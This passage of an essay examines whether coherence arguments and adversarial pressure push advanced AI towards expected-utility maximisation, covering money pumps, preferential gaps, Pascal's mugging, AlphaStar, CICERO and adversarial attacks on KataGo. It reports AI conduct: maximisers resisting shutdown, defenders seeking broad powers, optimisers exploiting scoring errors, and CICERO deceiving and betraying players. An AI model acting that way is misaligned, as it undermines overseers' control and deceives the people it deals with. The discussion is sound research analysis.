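Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might have no preference between them. If that person were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal piles of cash would make them prefer that pile. But many people would still have no preference. They have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which means they don't prefer either option but aren't indifferent between them.

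No single utility function can represent these preferences. The person ranks neither the egg nor the egg plus a dollar against the album, so the function would have to give all three the same number. But it would also have to give the egg plus a dollar a higher number than the egg alone, because the person prefers it.

One money pump seems to exploit agents with such gaps. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A-minus the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A-minus but can't rank B against either.

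1. The agent has A, and a trader offers B for it. The agent has no preference against the trade, so it may accept.
2. The trader then offers A-minus for B. The agent has no preference against this either, so it may accept again.

After trading A for B and then B for A-minus, the agent has A-minus instead of A. But it could have refused either trade without acting against its preferences. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent can trade A for B, but it then refuses A-minus and keeps B because it has already given up A.

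Under the proof's assumptions, the policy never forces the agent to act against its own preferences. Suppose the agent gave up A and now has only two options, one worse than A and the other worse still. Then giving up A could only have led to something worse, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A. The proof assumes that the agent knows what trades are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences.

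The policy also affects the arguments for the other axioms. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences. If an agent can safely do without completeness, those arguments don't apply to it as they stand.

One critic claimed to refute Thornley by combining a money pump with the Complete Class Theorem, which connects undominated policies with expected utility. A policy is dominated if another does at least as well in every respect the agent cares about and better in some. Thornley replied that the money pump rules out only cyclic preferences, while the theorem assumes preferences that are complete and transitive. The egg owner's preferences, for example, contain no cycle, but no utility function fits them.

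A commenter under *There are no coherence theorems* suggested a harder test, which is to take any agent whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility and look for a way either to take its money or to offer it money that it would pass up. The second possibility is a real difficulty. Suppose the agent has an egg, A, and can trade it for B and then trade B for A-plus, the same egg with an extra dollar. It might keep A and miss a certain gain, though it would never have chosen something worse than an option it had already refused.

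To avoid both kinds of loss, the agent has to compare whole plans. It can discard any plan that ends in a worse result than another available plan, then choose freely among the rest. In the first case it would end with A or B but never A-minus. In the second it would end with B or A-plus but never A. Sami Petersen later developed a formal rule along these lines and proved that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps under stated conditions. *Let's look for coherence theorems* gives a precise version of the disputed claim that every strategy other than utility maximisation is dominated, and proves it false in general.

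These results don't show that advanced AI will have preferential gaps, but they undermine the claim that it can't. The gaps might even be useful. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Such an agent could still work hard at its task. Under some further conditions, it would never give up anything to make a long run more likely than a short one, so it wouldn't spend resources preventing its own shutdown. An ordinary maximiser that could do more of its task by staying on would have a reason to resist shutdown.

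### Several utility functions in one agent

John Wentworth suggested in *Why Subagents?* that an agent that can't rank everything may still be made up of subagents that can. Each subagent has its own utility function, and the agent as a whole accepts a trade only if it strictly prefers the result.

Suppose one subagent cares about market value and the other about sentiment. The first values the egg at 5, the album at 1 and the egg minus a dollar at 4.9. The second values them at 1, 5 and 0.9. Both prefer the egg to the egg minus a dollar, but they disagree about whether the album is better than either. If the agent starts with the egg, the first subagent blocks the trade for the album, so the agent never reaches the second step of the pump. If it starts with the album, the second subagent blocks the trade for the egg. The agent therefore keeps whichever item it starts with, whereas a single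 maximiser that valued the two items differently and could trade them freely would end up with the same one either way.

Thornley points out that this rule fails when the agent has to accept an unrankable trade to reach a gain. An agent with the egg would refuse to trade it for the album, so it would never get the egg plus a dollar. Subagents that block trades one at a time can also miss bargains with each other. Suppose the first subagent would gain 3 from one trade and the second would lose 1, and another trade would do the reverse. Each trade would leave one subagent worse off, so the agent refuses both, although each subagent would gain 2 if the agent accepted both.

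Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that the possibility of such deals gives subagents an incentive to commit to something closer to a single utility function. Thornley replied that the argument covers only one rule for agents with incomplete preferences, the short-sighted one in which a subagent vetoes any trade that leaves it worse off. An agent that compared whole plans would accept both trades without merging its subagents.

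Thornley is right that the agent doesn't have to merge its subagents, but the bargain makes it look more like a maximiser. An agent that added the two subagents' utilities together would also accept both trades. More generally, if an agent can randomise between plans, every plan that isn't dominated maximises *some* weighted sum of its subagents' expected utilities. An observer could therefore describe its behaviour in any one planning problem as utility maximisation. But the agent's preferences don't fix the weights, so it could act on different weights in the next problem, and the description might not be much help in predicting what it would do.

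Whether a system resists exploitation also depends on who is trying to exploit it. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker proposes that a system is acting like an agent if you can't pump resources out of it, and the other wants to add "with respect to you". A market that an ordinary investor can't beat may still lose money to someone with better information, so one person's failure to exploit a system is weak evidence that nobody can.

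### Doubts about independence

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, doubts the independence axiom. Bales mentions Garrabrant's suggestion that the case for expected utility fails under one alternative to the standard decision theories. A sensible agent might break the axiom because it cares about fairness, for example.

Suppose Ann and Ben, a couple, choose the option with the highest product of their expected utilities, so that neither does well entirely at the other's expense. Living on the coast gives Ann 2 and Ben 6, for a product of 12. Living in the city gives Ann 5 and Ben 2, for a product of 10, so they prefer the coast.

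Now suppose there is an 80% chance that Ben will get a job abroad, which would give Ann 2 and Ben 10, and they have to choose where to live if he doesn't get it. With the coast as the fallback, their expected utilities are 2 and 9.2, and the product is 18.4. With the city, they are 2.6 and 8.4, and the product is about 21.8. They now prefer the city, because Ben is already likely to get what he wants. This violates the independence axiom, under which the chance of the job shouldn't affect their choice because it is the same in both gambles.

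A trader could try to exploit this. Before the couple hear about the job, the trader charges them a small fee to change their fallback from the coast to the city. If Ben doesn't get the job, they compare the coast and the city afresh and pay another fee to change back, so they have paid twice to end up with the fallback they started with. If he gets the job, they have paid once for a fallback they never used.

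The couple can avoid this by sticking to their plan and moving to the city, even though the coast would now have the higher product. Defenders of independence would say that a rational agent should choose whatever is best from now on. Ann could answer that she accepted the risk of moving abroad in return for the city, and that Ben shouldn't break the deal just because he lost the coin toss. As with preferential gaps, the money pump works only on an agent that forgets or abandons its earlier plan. A machine that can commit itself reliably may stick to its plan more easily than people do.

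### What exploitation would cost an advanced AI

Even if none of these escapes worked and every violation of the axioms were exploitable, an advanced AI might not obey every axiom. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the drawbacks of full protection from exploitation may outweigh the benefits.

Bales also points out that nobody has produced a money pump for continuity. The closest argument involves an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same amount to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on. That may be odd, but the agent gets a lower risk in return for its penny, so its loss isn't guaranteed. An AI that gave infinite weight to infinite suffering would behave this way, and he sees no reason to assume that developers or competition would get rid of such an AI.

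He is less sceptical than Thornley about completeness. He suspects that a money-pump argument for it succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, rather than how it decides, though he doesn't defend this at length.

Institutions under strong competitive pressure often remain exploitable. Suppose a company board has three members. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences may be consistent, but majority voting gives the board cyclic preferences like the fruit trader's. Many companies still use majority voting, so either nobody exploits the cycles much or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses.

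An AI could be in a similar position. To exploit a cycle in its preferences, someone must know about the cycle, want to use it and have the goods involved. If the AI has inconsistent preferences about a rare mineral, only a trader with access to the mineral can profit from them. An unlucky sequence of events could also cause the AI losses without any trader, but only through the inconsistencies that those events happened to involve.

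Removing every inconsistency would also take a lot of effort. Using that effort to make the system better at finance might save it more money. The computation needed for perfect consistency also grows quickly as the agent's picture of the world becomes more detailed. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts make more than a billion possible states. A system can reduce the work by using a coarser picture or approximating, but then it may be consistent only roughly, or only in common situations.

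An AI that designs its own successor might have another reason not to fix the problem. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack at least one of those preferences. The successor might then pay to get A instead of C. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would regard this as paying for a worse outcome.

Bales may underestimate how easily a capable system could find and repair its worst inconsistencies, especially if many copies of it made the same mistake millions of times a day. But he makes a strong case against the idea that it would repair all of them. Satisfying the axioms protects an agent only from losses caused by its own inconsistency. A perfectly consistent trader can still believe a fraudster's lies, give in to threats or lose to someone who understands the market better.

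Bales therefore expects at most some pressure on systems to behave like expected utility maximisers. This pressure should be strongest in the situations a system meets most often and in those where somebody is seriously trying to exploit it.

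## Why would adversaries push designs towards goal-directed optimisation?

Adversaries push designs towards goal-directed optimisation when they keep finding situations nobody has prepared for, because the system then has to work out what each possible action would lead to. The pressure is much weaker where a fixed policy, a simple rule or outside help gives enough protection. It favours goals about what the system defends over goals about the whole world, and it can make a simple utility function a disadvantage if rivals can read it.

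### The argument in five steps

An adversary is an agent that looks for situations in which a system does badly, and gains from finding them. Fraudsters, hackers, enemy armies and rival AI systems could all play this part. The argument goes like this:

1. An adversary searches for situations where the system fails.
2. Training examples can't cover all of those situations.
3. In a situation they don't cover, the system has to work out a response from its likely consequences.
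4. Anything that does this reliably is goal-directed, whether or not it contains a written utility function.
5. Systems that can't do it lose money, territory, computers or users to systems that can.

Average performance is a poor guide to how a system will do against an adversary. Suppose a language model that approves bank payments gets one request in 1,000 wrong. Ordinary customers will rarely notice. But a fraudster who can try 5,000 different requests has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then repeat it, raising the model's error rate on the fraudster's requests from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

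The second step is that training examples can cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations. If 20 features of a situation matter and each can take ten values, there are $10^{20}$ situations, and a trillion training examples cover at most one in 100 million of them. Models generalise, so they handle most of the others well enough, but the adversary chooses which situations they face.

To see the third and fourth steps, imagine that the system defending a company's network notices an intruder doing something that wasn't in its training data. It could disconnect the affected machine, which would stop the intruder but also halt the company's payments. Or it could watch for an hour to learn what the intruder is after. To choose well, it has to predict where each option leads and change course if the intruder does something unexpected. Doing this is goal-directed optimisation, even if the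 system is a language model reasoning in ordinary sentences.

If the argument works, it supports claim (c), that the systems that prevail will choose actions based on their expected outcomes. Claim (a), that explicit utility maximisers will prevail, needs further support.

### Omohundro on weaknesses and self-improvement

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, defines a vulnerability as something that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. Examples include circular preferences, which a money pump exploits, and inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a system assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. It would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets takes in $1.20 and pays out $1, whatever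 the weather.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro says adversaries have an incentive to find such irrationalities, "home in on them", and take the agent's money. Competing species do much the same to each other. Agents under this pressure become more rational over time.

However, he didn't think adversaries would make anything fully rational. He described a bird that mistook its reflection in his car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. If birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, the ones that ignored them would have had more offspring, but evolution corrects only the mistakes that actual situations expose. Similarly, economic competitors create pressure to fix only the weaknesses they are currently exploiting.

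Omohundro therefore gives the main role to self-improvement. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness, including those that nobody has attacked, and fix the ones that don't take too many resources to fix. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he concludes that such systems converge on the rational agent of economic theory. Omohundro (2008) adds that they will represent their goals as utility functions. He reasons that a system's goals may at first be implicit in its algorithms, but its future versions will make their own changes, which will serve its present goals only if it states those goals explicitly.

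This is an argument for claim (a), but it applies to systems that already have goals, because Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish something. We can learn little from it about whether a next-token predictor would acquire goals. The same is true of a version in an online question-and-answer thread for newcomers to AI safety. One contributor wrote that an AI that wasn't a utility maximiser would make more progress towards whatever goals it had if it turned itself into one. The contributor allowed exceptions if the AI had the goal of not being a maximiser or of not modifying itself, or if it expected other powerful agents to treat it better unchanged. The person who had asked the question wondered what such a change would mean for the United States. They could only think of one individual imposing his will on everyone else, and they doubted that this would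 help the country achieve its goals.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, separate two versions of Omohundro's thesis. They think he gives strong evidence that an AI *could* turn itself into a utility maximiser, because each step makes it better at its original goal. To show that this is *likely*, he would also have to show that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. One drawback is that a maximiser sacrifices anything missing from its utility function for the smallest gain in something that is included. If an agent cares about its user's health, the user's privacy and a third thing that it can't yet describe, it might write a function with only the first two and permanently lose the third. An agent that knew how poorly it understood itself could reasonably decide not to take that risk.

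They also cite humans as a counterexample, since many people make no effort to become more rational and some damage their minds for pleasure. A critic replied that this proves little, because rationality is a means to other ends, and giving some of it up for pleasure is no stranger than spending money on a holiday. The critic added that people's short lives leave them little time to benefit from the effort of learning. This is a fair answer about humans, but it doesn't address the danger of leaving something out of the utility function.

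Omohundro's argument also depends on who improves the system. At present, developers decide which of a language model's flaws to fix, and they start with the ones that cost them money or embarrass them. Such selective repair is much closer to the patchy pressure on the bird than to a system that searches itself for every weakness. That would change if developers let AI systems redesign their successors without much supervision.

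### What rock-paper-scissors shows

The previous section was about agents that lose by their own standards because their preferences conflict. In game theory, exploitability measures something different, which is how much a policy loses, compared with the best it could guarantee, to the opponent that answers it best. For a game between two players in which one's gain is the other's loss, we can write the exploitability of a policy $\pi$ as

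$$\varepsilon(\pi)=v-\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)$$

where $v$ is the highest average payoff that any policy can guarantee, $\sigma$ runs over the opponent's policies, and $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average payoff of $\pi$ against $\sigma$.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, $v$ is 0. Suppose a model learns to play by imitating people who choose rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always plays paper beats it 40% of the time and loses to it 30% of the time, so the imitator loses 0.1 points a round on average, or about 100 points over 1,000 rounds. No opponent can do better, so the imitator's exploitability is 0.1.

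The table compares the imitator's average score with those of two other policies:

| Opponent always plays | Imitator (40/30/30) | Equal thirds | Always paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0.1 | 0 | −1 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent. This policy is a fixed table of three numbers. It involves no search, no model of the opponent and no goal, although somebody had to work out the numbers in advance.

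The last column shows what a naive optimiser would do after studying the imitator. It would always play paper, which is the best response to the imitator and earns 0.1 a round. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every time, so the optimiser's exploitability is 1, ten times the imitator's, even if its preferences are perfectly consistent. Choosing the action with the best expected result, given a guess about the opponent, can therefore make a player easier to exploit than copying people would.

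Adversaries select for behaviour that is hard to exploit, however the system produces it. They select for search only where a table of good responses would be too large. With $10^{20}$ situations, a table with one byte for each would take up 100 million terabytes. Even then, search isn't strictly necessary, because a neural network can compress a huge table by learning its patterns. But compression introduces errors, and an adversary will look for them. A system that can check a proposed response by working out what would happen next can catch some of these errors.

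Against the imitator, the equal-thirds player only breaks even, while the player who always chooses paper wins on average. If both play a thousand naive imitators, the paper player will finish ahead, at least until it meets an opponent who plays scissors. Players therefore do better by modelling and exploiting others when most opponents are weak, and by being cautious when most are strong. The exploiter also needs around 200 rounds to tell a 40% rate of rock from a fair 33% with reasonable confidence, so an imitator that changes its habits every 50 rounds would be fairly safe.

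### Defences that don't require planning

Rock-paper-scissors is an especially simple game, but many practical defences also don't require the system to predict what an attacker will do. A bank can cut off anyone who makes 20 failed requests, which reduces the fraudster's chance of finding a flaw from 99.3% to about 2%. This limit wouldn't help if the fraudster could practise on a private copy of the model, which anyone can do when developers publish the weights. The bank can also require a second signature for every transfer above $10,000. This rule works equally well against a story the model has never seen, because it applies whatever the story is.

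Isolation is an even cruder defence, since nobody can email a malicious instruction to a machine that receives no email. Random checks work for the same reason as the equal-thirds policy, because smugglers can't plan around an inspection that even the inspectors can't predict. People can also repair a system after an attack. If attackers need a month to find each new flaw and the developers fix it within a day, flaws that each lose $10,000 a day cost only about $10,000 a month. If attackers find a new flaw like this every minute, the losses are disastrous.

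Omohundro himself proposed defences that would let a weak system survive next to a strong one. In his 2007 talk, he suggested that the weaker system could scramble its store of usable energy with a key that only it holds. If attacked, it would throw away the key and leave nothing worth taking, so the stronger system would do better to trade. His company, Self-Aware Systems (2009), published a related idea called "Mutually Assured Distraction". Certain problems are probably easier to pose than to solve, so a weaker system could make itself so complicated that a rival would waste resources trying to understand it.

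These examples weaken the third step of the argument considerably, but most of them move the planning elsewhere instead of eliminating it. Someone had to foresee the kind of fraud that a second signature prevents, and someone has to decide when the rule needs changing. As long as people can do this quickly enough, the model doesn't have to. If attacks become too fast or too complicated for people to handle, people will be tempted to hand the job to a system that plans. This could be a separate system that supervises the language model, in which case the whole arrangement would be goal-directed even if the language model wasn't.

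Defences also have drawbacks. A machine without email is less useful, and a company that requires two signatures for every payment will annoy its customers. The argument from adversaries is strongest for systems that must accept requests from strangers, act quickly and do many different things, and people generally want AI agents to do all three.

### Kosoy's argument from defence against hostile AI

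Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, made a much more ambitious version of the argument in a critical review of Shah's essay on coherence. She agrees with Shah that the coherence theorems don't imply goals. But she thinks that protecting the world from hostile AI would take very sophisticated long-term plans, which might have to reorganise the physical world drastically. In her view, the ability to produce such plans is almost by definition goal-directed.

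She also expects that a system that learns to plan by imitating people would lose to one that plans from the start, because the imitator would use its computing power less efficiently and avoid more risks. Even a faster copy of a human mind might need more experience than necessary to learn something new.

Shah answered that the ability to plan needn't come with a desire for power. Google Maps finds good routes without trying to acquire resources, and an AI could likewise find plans that people then carry out. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works only within a model of the world somebody gave it. A generally intelligent system builds its own model, and any sufficiently good model shows that resources and power are useful for almost everything. She didn't think it mattered much who carries out the plan. If people follow a plan they can't understand, they are just an extension of the AI, and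 if they can understand it, they might as well approve it and let the AI do the work.

Kosoy is right that Google Maps is too narrow an example to settle the matter, but Drexler's distinction between acting on final goals and only reasoning about them still applies. People who carry out a plan themselves can also stop halfway if something looks wrong, which is a safeguard even if it slows them down. Kosoy also accepts that a well-designed AI would have goals only in a weak sense, since it would serve a user whose preferences shift.

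Her argument also depends on the order of events. In one of her scenarios, an AI can gain a decisive advantage before any AI can imitate people well, so imitators arrive too late to help. In a more hopeful one, no AI can gain that advantage until AIs can imitate people accurately, for long periods and faster than real time. Imitators could then do the defensive work, though a hostile planner released before the defences were ready would probably still win. So far, events have been closer to the hopeful scenario, because language models learned to imitate people's writing before anyone built a dangerous planner from scratch. But attackers can now take a good imitator and train it for reward instead of starting from scratch.

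### How far would a defender's goals extend?

Even where defence requires planning, the system only needs goals for its particular task. A system that protects a hospital's network needs goals about what happens on that network. A goal of reorganising the hospital's finances wouldn't help it defend the network, and an adversary can't exploit the system's lack of preferences about those finances.

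Defensive tasks can grow in scope. If attackers use servers in other countries, the defender would do better if it could find and disable those servers. If the attackers have more computing power, the defender would do better with more of its own. A system with a narrow goal, such as keeping one network safe, can therefore have reason to take broad actions if it is able to. Kosoy's example is the extreme case, because an adversary that could attack from anywhere by any means would give the defender a reason to watch everything.

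Whether the defender takes such actions depends largely on what its owners allow and train it to do. A security guard might be more effective with the power to search every house in the city, but guards don't usually try to get that power. Adversaries give people a reason to widen a defender's powers, but people still have to decide whether the added safety is worth the risk of a more powerful defender.

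### When do exploitable systems lose ground?

The last of the five steps is that exploitable systems will be replaced. Byrnes's classroom stock market is a good test of this claim. His critic expected the players with favourite numbers to go broke, and thought that markets push towards coherence even if nobody in them cares about being coherent.

Suppose a share will be worth $500 at the end of the lesson, and one pupil keeps paying $666 for it because the number is funny. The pupil loses $166 to the seller on each purchase, so a pupil who starts with $10,000 can do this fewer than 60 times. After that, the price depends on the other players and will probably settle near $500. The pupil's tastes haven't changed, but the money has moved to other players, and this would have happened even if they were following a simple rule such as "sell above $500".

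But the pupil can go on like this all year if the teacher tops up everyone's account each morning. Similarly, a company that earns $1 billion a year from a language model may barely notice losing $1 million a year to people who trick the model. One participant in the question-and-answer thread pointed out more generally that a wasteful agent with many resources can beat an efficient one with few.

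Armstrong and colleagues, like Bales, expect strong pressure only where rivals are likely to use the weaknesses they find. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing tricks, but they don't usually lose money to the same blatant trick repeatedly. Armstrong and colleagues also think groups might agree to give up some individual rationality for the sake of cohesion.

### Threats against a known goal

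A utility function can itself be a weakness if other agents know what it is. Suppose an AI cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. Someone who wants its help can threaten to destroy paperclips, and a simple maximiser gives in whenever

$$p\,L>D$$

where $p$ is the probability that the threat is real, $L$ is the number of paperclips it would lose, and $D$ is the cost of the demand in paperclips. If a stranger claims to be able to destroy $10^{20}$ paperclips and the AI gives this a probability of one in a trillion, the expected loss is 100 million paperclips. It should then hand over a million to be safe. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. The mugger has found no inconsistency in the AI's preferences, and the technique works because the AI follows them so faithfully.

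*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses this and several other ways agents can use a maximiser's goal against it. The orthogonality thesis is the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Defenders of the classical theory usually add that an AI will protect its goal, since an AI that wants paperclips will judge any change by how many paperclips result. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI with powerful neighbours may change its goal because the change could result in more paperclips.

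Suppose two agents must divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If one of them would visibly suffer a huge loss of utility from receiving less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. An ordinary maximiser of money therefore has a reason to turn itself into this stubborn kind of agent, although two stubborn agents would get nothing from each other. Omohundro had already noted, crediting Carl Shulman, that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function to deter attackers. It could similarly deter blackmailers by making itself hate giving in to them.

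The best change to a design isn't always obvious. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong goes away (worth 0 to the AI), one who knows it is weak destroys it (−10), and one who is unsure only raids the fields (−2). If everyone knows the AI can't lie, it will say so when the castle is strong, so its silence reveals a weak castle, and it averages −5. If everyone knows it can lie, attackers will ignore what it says and it will always get −2, so in this case it is better off without a reputation for honesty.

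Miller and colleagues set three conditions for an AI to change its utility function. The AI must expect the change to lead to better outcomes as judged by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least in part. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would not meet the second condition, so it would keep its original goal.

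An AI can make a series of changes to its goal that each seem sensible and end with a result that is very bad by its original goal. In one example, an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants thumbtacks form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives equal weight to both. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, while surrender would give 30 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the shared function, war scores 10 and surrender scores 15, so they surrender. The AI that originally wanted paperclips now hates them, even though it agreed to every step. It could have prevented this by refusing any later change that was bad for paperclips, but then its first partner would have had less reason to trust it.

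Weak agents are especially open to letting others change their goals. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated one might accept new goals that keep part of its old ones rather than be destroyed.

The most extreme prediction is for what Miller and colleagues call a hyper-competitive environment, where many AIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive, and falling slightly behind is fatal. Suppose each AI gives a fraction $p$ of its utility function to being an attractive ally and a dangerous enemy, and the rest to its original goal. If every AI has $p$ at 20%, one that moves to 21% gets more resources, and the others must follow or die. This continues until $p$ is close to 100% and the original goals have almost no weight.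 The AIs could stop it by agreeing on a limit, but each would have an incentive to exceed it.

This argument is theoretical, with no experiments to support it, and its conditions are very demanding. It also assumes that others can read a system's utility function, which nobody can do reliably with a present-day neural network. But they can learn a lot about a system's aims by watching what it does, and they have many chances to watch a model that talks to millions of people. A language model without a stable goal is harder to threaten in this way, though someone with a good story may manipulate it just as effectively.

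If the argument is even partly right, adversaries favour agents that bargain well over the simple maximiser of the classical theory, which protects its one goal no matter what. They may also favour more than one kind of agent. Suppose two passive agents that meet get 2 points each, two aggressive ones lose 2 each by fighting, and an aggressive agent takes 4 from a meeting with a passive one, which gets nothing. Whichever type is rarer does better on average, and the two do equally well when each makes up half the population, so competition can go on indefinitely without either displacing the other.

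## How have imitators and optimisers fared against opponents?

Systems that optimise for winning have usually done better against capable opponents than systems that only imitate people. However, the best AI players of several complicated games started from imitation and stayed close to human play. Optimisation also hasn't made systems safe from exploitation. A Go program far stronger than any human still loses to a trick that amateurs easily avoid, and a system that searches hard for high scores can exploit errors in its own scoring.

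### StarCraft: practice against players that look for weaknesses

In the video game StarCraft II, players build economies and armies while seeing only part of the map. Many of its strategies beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) is a useful test because its developers measured its performance before and after it was trained to win. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe how they first trained it to predict human players' actions in 971,000 recorded games, much as pretraining teaches a language model to predict text. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

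The imitation-only version ranked above 84% of human players on the game's official online ladder, and the final version ranked above 99.8%. The imitation stage ended with training on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200, but the imitator's rating averaged only 3,699. After reinforcement learning, the agents reached ratings between 5,835 and 6,275. One likely reason for the gap is that an imitator's small mistakes lead to situations that experts rarely get into, so the experts' games don't show how to recover.

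Optimisation alone did much worse than imitation alone, though. In a simplified setup, the developers compared versions that used human data in different ways, on a scale where a player that does nothing scores 0:

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
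| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

A beginner trying random actions will almost never build an air force and use it well, because that takes thousands of correct steps. The human data kept such strategies in use long enough for reinforcement learning to improve them.

AlphaStar also trained against "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses. Some played only against the current main agents, while others looked for strategies that no agent in the population could beat. The main agents practised most against the opponents that beat them most often. If opponents are weighted by the square of their chance of winning, one that wins half its games comes up 25 times as often as one that wins a tenth. Vinyals and colleagues chose this kind of weighting because an agent that maximises its average win rate can ignore a rare strategy that always beats it. Adding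 both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824, a gap at which the stronger player should win about 84% of games.

The AlphaStar result supports the claim that adversaries select for robust behaviour, but not the claim that they select for explicit maximisers. AlphaStar doesn't search ahead during a game. Its network outputs action probabilities, and the optimisation happened in training. The online games were also a fairly weak test of robustness, because opponents couldn't study AlphaStar. It played under anonymous accounts, and the final version played only 30 games with each of the game's three races. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play.

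Later game-playing systems continued to combine imitation with optimisation. According to *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), populations of agents with dedicated exploiters are a popular architecture, and developers often use expert human games to start training in complex environments.

### Diplomacy: planning that stays close to human play

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Opponents can manipulate an imitator through the messages they send it. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a player who tells the agent how glad they are that it agreed to move out of Paris. In human games, people usually write this after a real agreement, so the message is good evidence that the army will leave. An imitator predicts what a person who received this message would do, so it tends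 to leave Paris even though it never agreed to anything.

Meta's researchers had already found that planning helped in the version of Diplomacy without messages. In 2020 they added search to a player trained to imitate humans. It ranked in the top 2% of human players on a popular website, and expert players failed to find a way to exploit it. In 2021 they trained a player from scratch by having it play against itself, but its strategy was incompatible with those of players trained on human games. Self-play works well in two-player contests like chess, where it can find a strategy that no opponent can beat. In a game of alliances, a player whose strategy nobody understands may fail to find allies.

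The researchers made the planner seek a high score, with a penalty for unusual moves. The formula is the same as for a language model trained with a KL penalty, except that the starting probabilities are those of human moves, a move's expected value replaces the reward, and lambda replaces beta. Suppose the misleading message makes a human-like player 90% likely to leave Paris, which is worth 0.2, and 10% likely to stay, which is worth 0.6. With lambda at 1, the planner stays only 14% of the time. With lambda at 0.1, it stays 86% of the time. The message still affects the planner, but a move's low expected value can now outweigh the message's influence.

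CICERO, Meta's full Diplomacy player, used a version of this method. According to USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, it learned from 125,261 human games and also played against copies of itself to improve its strategy. Each turn, it predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, then planned its moves and revised the predictions. A language model wrote messages to suit the plan. Meta's *AI Gameplay* reports that CICERO played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous league, sending an average of 130 messages a game. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

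CICERO is strong evidence for the third step of the adversary argument, that a system facing manipulation does better if it works out consequences. Its planner was quite close to an explicit maximiser, since it calculated values and chose moves partly by them. But CICERO was far from general. A participant in the online discussion *Meta AI announces Cicero* pointed out that Meta had built a complicated, specialised system instead of fine-tuning a language model into a general agent that could also play Diplomacy.

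Planning also changed how the system treated people. CICERO's developers wanted it to be honest, and trained it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, gives several examples of CICERO deceiving or betraying other players anyway. Playing as France, it plotted with Germany to trick England, and reported back to Germany once England believed that CICERO was protecting the North Sea. Playing as Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. In the second case, CICERO's messages could have matched its plan when it sent them. The planner was free to choose a different plan on the next turn, and the training for honest messages gave it no reason to keep earlier promises.

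CICERO seems to have won mainly through better strategy rather than deception. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games, with more than 200 hours of human play, and found that CICERO consistently outplayed people but was weak at deceiving and persuading them.

### Go: superhuman, but easy to trick

If optimisation protects systems from adversaries, Go programs should be among the safest. KataGo learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and it searches ahead before each move. The rules of Go are fixed, and an attacker can only place stones or pass.

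Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could check what KataGo's network would play in any position but couldn't see its weights. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers blocked the trick with a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

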